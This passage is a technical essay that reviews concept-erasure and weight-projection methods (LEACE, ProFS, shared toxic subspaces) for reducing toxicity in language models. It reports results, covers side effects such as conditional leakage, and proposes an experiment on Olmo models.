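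It does cause less collateral change when the directions overlap less. In the noisy version of the two-dimensional example, the collateral change is 0.09 when the cosine between toxicity and religion is 0.8, and it would be 0.04 if the two directions were perpendicular. For orthogonal projection, the values are 0.20 and 0.04, so a developer who uses projection would benefit more from reduced overlap.

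The formula predicts only a small benefit for Li and colleagues' models. In an attention head with 70% probe accuracy, the 0.9-point gain from 4chan data would raise m from about 1.10 to 1.21. Even if |Δ| stayed the same, the mean squared change needed to erase toxicity from that head would fall by only about 7%.

Squared change is also only a rough guide to damage. A small change in a direction that later layers rely on can hurt a model more than a large change elsewhere.

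### Erasing the wrong thing

So far, mentions of a religion have been equally common in toxic and non-toxic texts. Correlation creates a problem that even LEACE can't avoid. In the earlier example of correlated features, toxicity adds (1, 0) and religion adds (0, 1), but toxic texts mention a religion more often (80% against 20%), which tilts the difference of means to (1, 0.6). With no noise and equally large classes, LEACE changes the activations as follows:

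| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mentions religion | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.7) |
| Toxic, no mention | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.3) |
| Non-toxic, mentions religion | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.3) |
| Non-toxic, no mention | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) |

Both classes now have the average (0.5, 0.5), so a newly trained logistic-regression probe could do no better than a constant guess. But the edit has distorted the religion coordinate, changing it from 1 to either 0.7 or 1.3 for every text that mentions a religion. Among those texts, this coordinate now perfectly separates the toxic ones from the rest.

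*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional leakage and proves that it is unavoidable if the linear signal for religion is kept. Suppose that a linear score for religion is still higher, on average, for texts that mention a religion than for texts that don't, and that toxicity makes no difference to the average within either group. Since toxic texts mention religion more often, their average score must then be higher than that of non-toxic texts. But linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. So the eraser must either remove the linear signal for religion or leave toxicity readable within at least one of the groups.

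He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, trying to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. They intended to use the X-rays to diagnose a collapsed lung, which was visible in 88% of those with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, but the AUC of linear probes for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit.

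They then fitted a variant of LEACE that equalizes the averages separately for patients with and without the diagnosis. The linear probe for the diagnosis recovered to 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to detect as before among patients with the same diagnosis (0.767). However, the tube becomes easier to detect across all patients, because it is strongly associated with the diagnosis.

The results apply to toxicity only by analogy, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of data. Suppose, as before, that half of toxic passages mention a minority group, compared with 5% of other passages, and that a linear probe detects such mentions with an AUC of 0.98. An approximation by He and colleagues, which assumes bell-shaped scores, predicts that after LEACE removes toxicity, the AUC for telling abuse about a minority from harmless text that mentions no minority would fall to about 0.87. The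 edited model would be worse at recognizing whom an insult is about.

A developer can avoid much of this damage by fitting the eraser to labelled texts in which toxicity is not correlated with the group mentioned. ToxiGen is balanced within each group, so an eraser fitted to it should remove little information about which group a statement mentions. Comments collected from a forum would lack this balance. Adding more 4chan data to pretraining would not prevent the damage either, because it comes from the correlation in the labelled texts and occurs even when the model's feature directions are perpendicular.

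Another problem is that nonlinear classifiers can still recover erased attributes. He and colleagues also erased attributes such as smiling from embeddings of celebrity photographs. On new images, linear classifiers recovered the erased attributes with an average AUC of 0.54–0.55, depending on the model, but small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

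### The first toxic subspace

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji tried to erase toxicity from BERT sentence embeddings before LEACE existed (*Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, 2021). BERT is an older language model that represents text but isn't designed to write it. They used a toxicity classifier to find the words that made each sentence toxic, then masked those words one at a time until the sentence counted as harmless. They treated the differences between the original and masked embeddings as toxic directions, identified seven main components, and projected these out of new embeddings.

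A linear classifier flagged 867 of 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments before the edit and 14 after it. The directions found in Wikipedia comments also transferred to news-site comments, where they reduced the number flagged to 3 in 1,000.

However, Wang and colleagues trained the classifier before the edit and did not train a new one afterwards, so their result doesn't establish that the information was gone. If the edit moved all embeddings to the non-toxic side of the old boundary, the old classifier would flag almost nothing, even if a new boundary could still separate the classes.

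The edit also changed the embeddings more than Wang and colleagues suggest. They report that edited embeddings typically had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 with the originals, and conclude that the meaning had not changed much. For an orthogonal projection, a cosine of 0.8 means that the edit removed 36% of the embedding's squared length, and 0.7 means that it removed 51%. Some of what it removed may have been a component shared by all sentences. Wang and colleagues chose not to generate text, so they could not observe how the edit affected a model's writing.

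### Projecting toxicity out of a model's weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, applied the idea to models that write text. Their method, ProFS, works on one layer at a time:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and subtract the non-toxic activations from the toxic ones. Anything that the two sentences in a pair share, such as their topic, should largely cancel.
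2. Compute the average non-toxic activation, and remove its direction from the differences. This direction mostly represents punctuation and very common words, which the edit should not touch.
3. Find the main directions of the remaining differences using singular value decomposition. Keep the top two in GPT-2 and the top ten in larger models.
4. Project these directions out of the matrix that the layer's MLP uses to write to the residual stream.

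Uppaal and colleagues applied this from a middle layer upwards. They tested GPT-2 on the same 1,199 RealToxicityPrompts that Lee and colleagues used and scored the output with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Average toxicity fell from 0.480 to 0.268. Perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, rose from 29.7 to 32.5 on Wikipedia text, so the loss rose by 0.09.

When they skipped step 2, toxicity fell to 0.099, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. This is a clear case of damage from shared directions. The toxic and non-toxic sentences apparently also differed along the common-word direction, so erasing every difference between them removed something necessary for generating any text. The low toxicity score is misleading because broken text is rarely abusive.

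Choosing how many directions to remove poses a similar problem. In GPT-2, the two largest directions corresponded to swearwords and rude language, but the third and fourth corresponded to words like "disclaimer" and "nation". Also removing the third and fourth would probably have damaged the model's ability to write about politics.

### Single vectors and a shared subspace

Lee and colleagues found that certain MLP vectors in GPT-2 promote toxic words. *Projecting Out the Malice* reports that switching such vectors off has little effect. Switching off the 500 vectors closest to a toxicity probe lowered average toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. GPT-2 has about 98,000 MLP vectors, and many outside those 500 can contribute to toxic output. Some harmless-looking vectors promote swearwords when the model gives them a negative weight.

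In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a subspace shared by all layers. They extracted candidate directions from each layer, much as Uppaal and colleagues did, and ranked them by how many of the vocabulary words closest to each one were on a list of bad words. They then combined the highest-ranked directions into one subspace and projected it out of the MLP weights. *Projecting Out the Malice* tested a revised version of this method on newer models.

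The table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, followed by perplexity. The first four rows come from Duan and colleagues, and the others from *Projecting Out the Malice*. DPO is the fine-tuning method that Li and colleagues also tested.

| Model | Unedited | DPO | ProFS | Shared subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.480 / 29.7 | 0.363 / 29.9 | 0.268 / 32.5 | 0.208 / 32.3 |
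| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 / 13.2 | 0.437 / 14.0 | 0.374 / 14.5 | 0.283 / 14.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.465 / 14.7 | 0.453 / 14.4 | 0.435 / 13.8 | 0.352 / 14.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.425 / 7.5 | 0.364 / 7.5 | 0.304 / 8.0 | 0.271 / 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 10.6 | 0.392 / 11.3 | 0.317 / 12.5 | 0.253 / 11.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 9.7 | 0.292 / 9.9 | 0.227 / 10.8 | 0.214 / 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 / 9.7 | 0.275 / 10.7 | 0.296 / 11.6 | 0.245 / 11.2 |
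| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 / 15.8 | 0.291 / 15.2 | 0.231 / 18.8 | 0.228 / 17.4 |

Projecting out the shared subspace cut toxicity by 24–57% and raised the loss by at most 0.14. Asking the model to check its own output worked about as well in two of the newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and barely changed perplexity. A developer who only wants polite output may therefore not need to edit the weights.

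*Projecting Out the Malice* also removed random subspaces with as many dimensions as the toxic subspace. This hardly changed toxicity, but it raised perplexity more than removing the toxic subspace did in all four models. In Qwen3-8B, for example, perplexity rose to 13.8 instead of 11.4. This suggests that toxicity in these models doesn't overlap with what they need for ordinary text any more than a random subspace does.

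A model could still get worse on particular subjects without much change in its average perplexity. Duan and colleagues list the words closest to the main directions they removed. In GPT-J and OPT, the second direction is associated with "male" and "female" as well as with sexual words. Removing it could make a model less likely to mention gender at all. Li and colleagues' argument is about this kind of overlap with a benign feature, but the experiments did not measure how well the edited models write about men and women.

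Perplexity also depends heavily on the layer where editing starts. When Duan and colleagues edited Mistral from its second layer onwards, perplexity rose to 231.7, but when they started one layer later, it was 9.7. This difference should not be attributed to overlap alone, because errors in early layers affect all later layers.

### Erasing toxicity or suppressing swearwords

These experiments measured how toxic the models' output was, not how well a linear classifier could detect toxicity inside the models. Uppaal and colleagues and Duan and colleagues edited only the MLPs, so attention heads could still carry information about toxicity. The edited models may detect toxic text as well as before while producing less of it.

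That might be the best outcome for a polite model. A model that cannot recognize abuse would be a poor moderator, and it might fail to follow an instruction to avoid toxic content. Li and colleagues found that prompting worked better in the model trained on more 4chan data, which suggests that recognition is useful.

The methods also favour explicit toxicity. Duan and colleagues used a list of bad words to choose directions, and Detoxify scored only the first ten tokens of each continuation. Neither step is well suited to demeaning stereotypes expressed in polite language, which make up most of ToxiGen's toxic statements.

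In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to take more context into account. They had models continue 2,000 toxic prompts, scored each complete continuation for toxicity, and counted a token as toxic if removing it lowered the score enough. For each toxic token, they computed how the final activation would have to change to make that token more likely. They then projected the main directions of these changes out of the final activations during generation, which reduced toxicity by 38% in Mistral-7B.

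Their directions are still close to a list of words, because the required change is the token's own unembedding vector minus a weighted average of all tokens' unembedding vectors. Projecting these directions out makes toxic words less likely but doesn't alter how earlier layers represent toxicity.

Gaintseva and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of eraser matters for toxicity too, although they tested replacing toxicity with helpfulness, not erasing it. In Llama-2-7B-chat, a method based on orthogonal projection left toxicity at about 0.37–0.38. At its strongest setting, it reduced a score for preserving unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics, from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.1. A version that corrects for covariance, as LEACE does, lowered toxicity slightly, to 0.35, and did not change the preservation score.

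### An experiment on the Olmo models

None of these experiments compared models that differ only in how much toxic text was in their pretraining data, so premise 4's prediction about erasure remains untested. Comparing the models in the table can't test it either. The shared-subspace method removed 57% of GPT-2's toxicity and only 24% of OPT's, but those models also differ in size, architecture and the rest of their training data.

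Li and colleagues' twelve Olmo models would be enough to test the prediction. Researchers could fit LEACE to texts in which toxicity is independent of group mentions, dialect and topic. They would edit the layers in order and fit each eraser to activations changed by the earlier edits, as Belrose and colleagues did for part of speech. Otherwise, later layers might rebuild what earlier edits removed.

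Estimating the covariance of a thousand or more dimensions takes many examples, but the examples don't need toxicity labels. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 examples for the covariance and only 1,000 for each concept. An error in the covariance makes the edit larger than necessary, while an error in Δ leaves some toxicity readable.

The covariance would also provide a measure of overlap that doesn't require a list of features. This measure is the share of variation along Δ, among texts of the same class, that a linear model can predict from the perpendicular directions. In the noisy two-dimensional example, the share is 55% when toxicity and religion have a cosine of 0.8, and zero when they are perpendicular. If more toxic pretraining text reduces overlap, the share should fall steadily from the clean models to those with 25% 4chan data. The measure would miss a feature that lies exactly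 along Δ, so researchers should also compute cosines with a few likely candidates.

Researchers would measure the damage by comparing each model's loss on harmless texts about religion, sexual orientation and chemistry before and after the edit. They would also erase a control concept, such as past tense, because training on more tokens might make every concept easier to erase. If premise 4 is right, erasing toxicity should do less damage as the 4chan share rises, with the largest drop on the subjects that overlapped with toxicity. The damage from erasing the control concept should change much less.

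The comparison is fair only if erasure succeeds equally well in every model. Otherwise, a model might seem less damaged by the edit only because the edit removed less of its toxicity information. To check this, researchers would need to train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations and test them separately on texts that do and don't mention a minority group.
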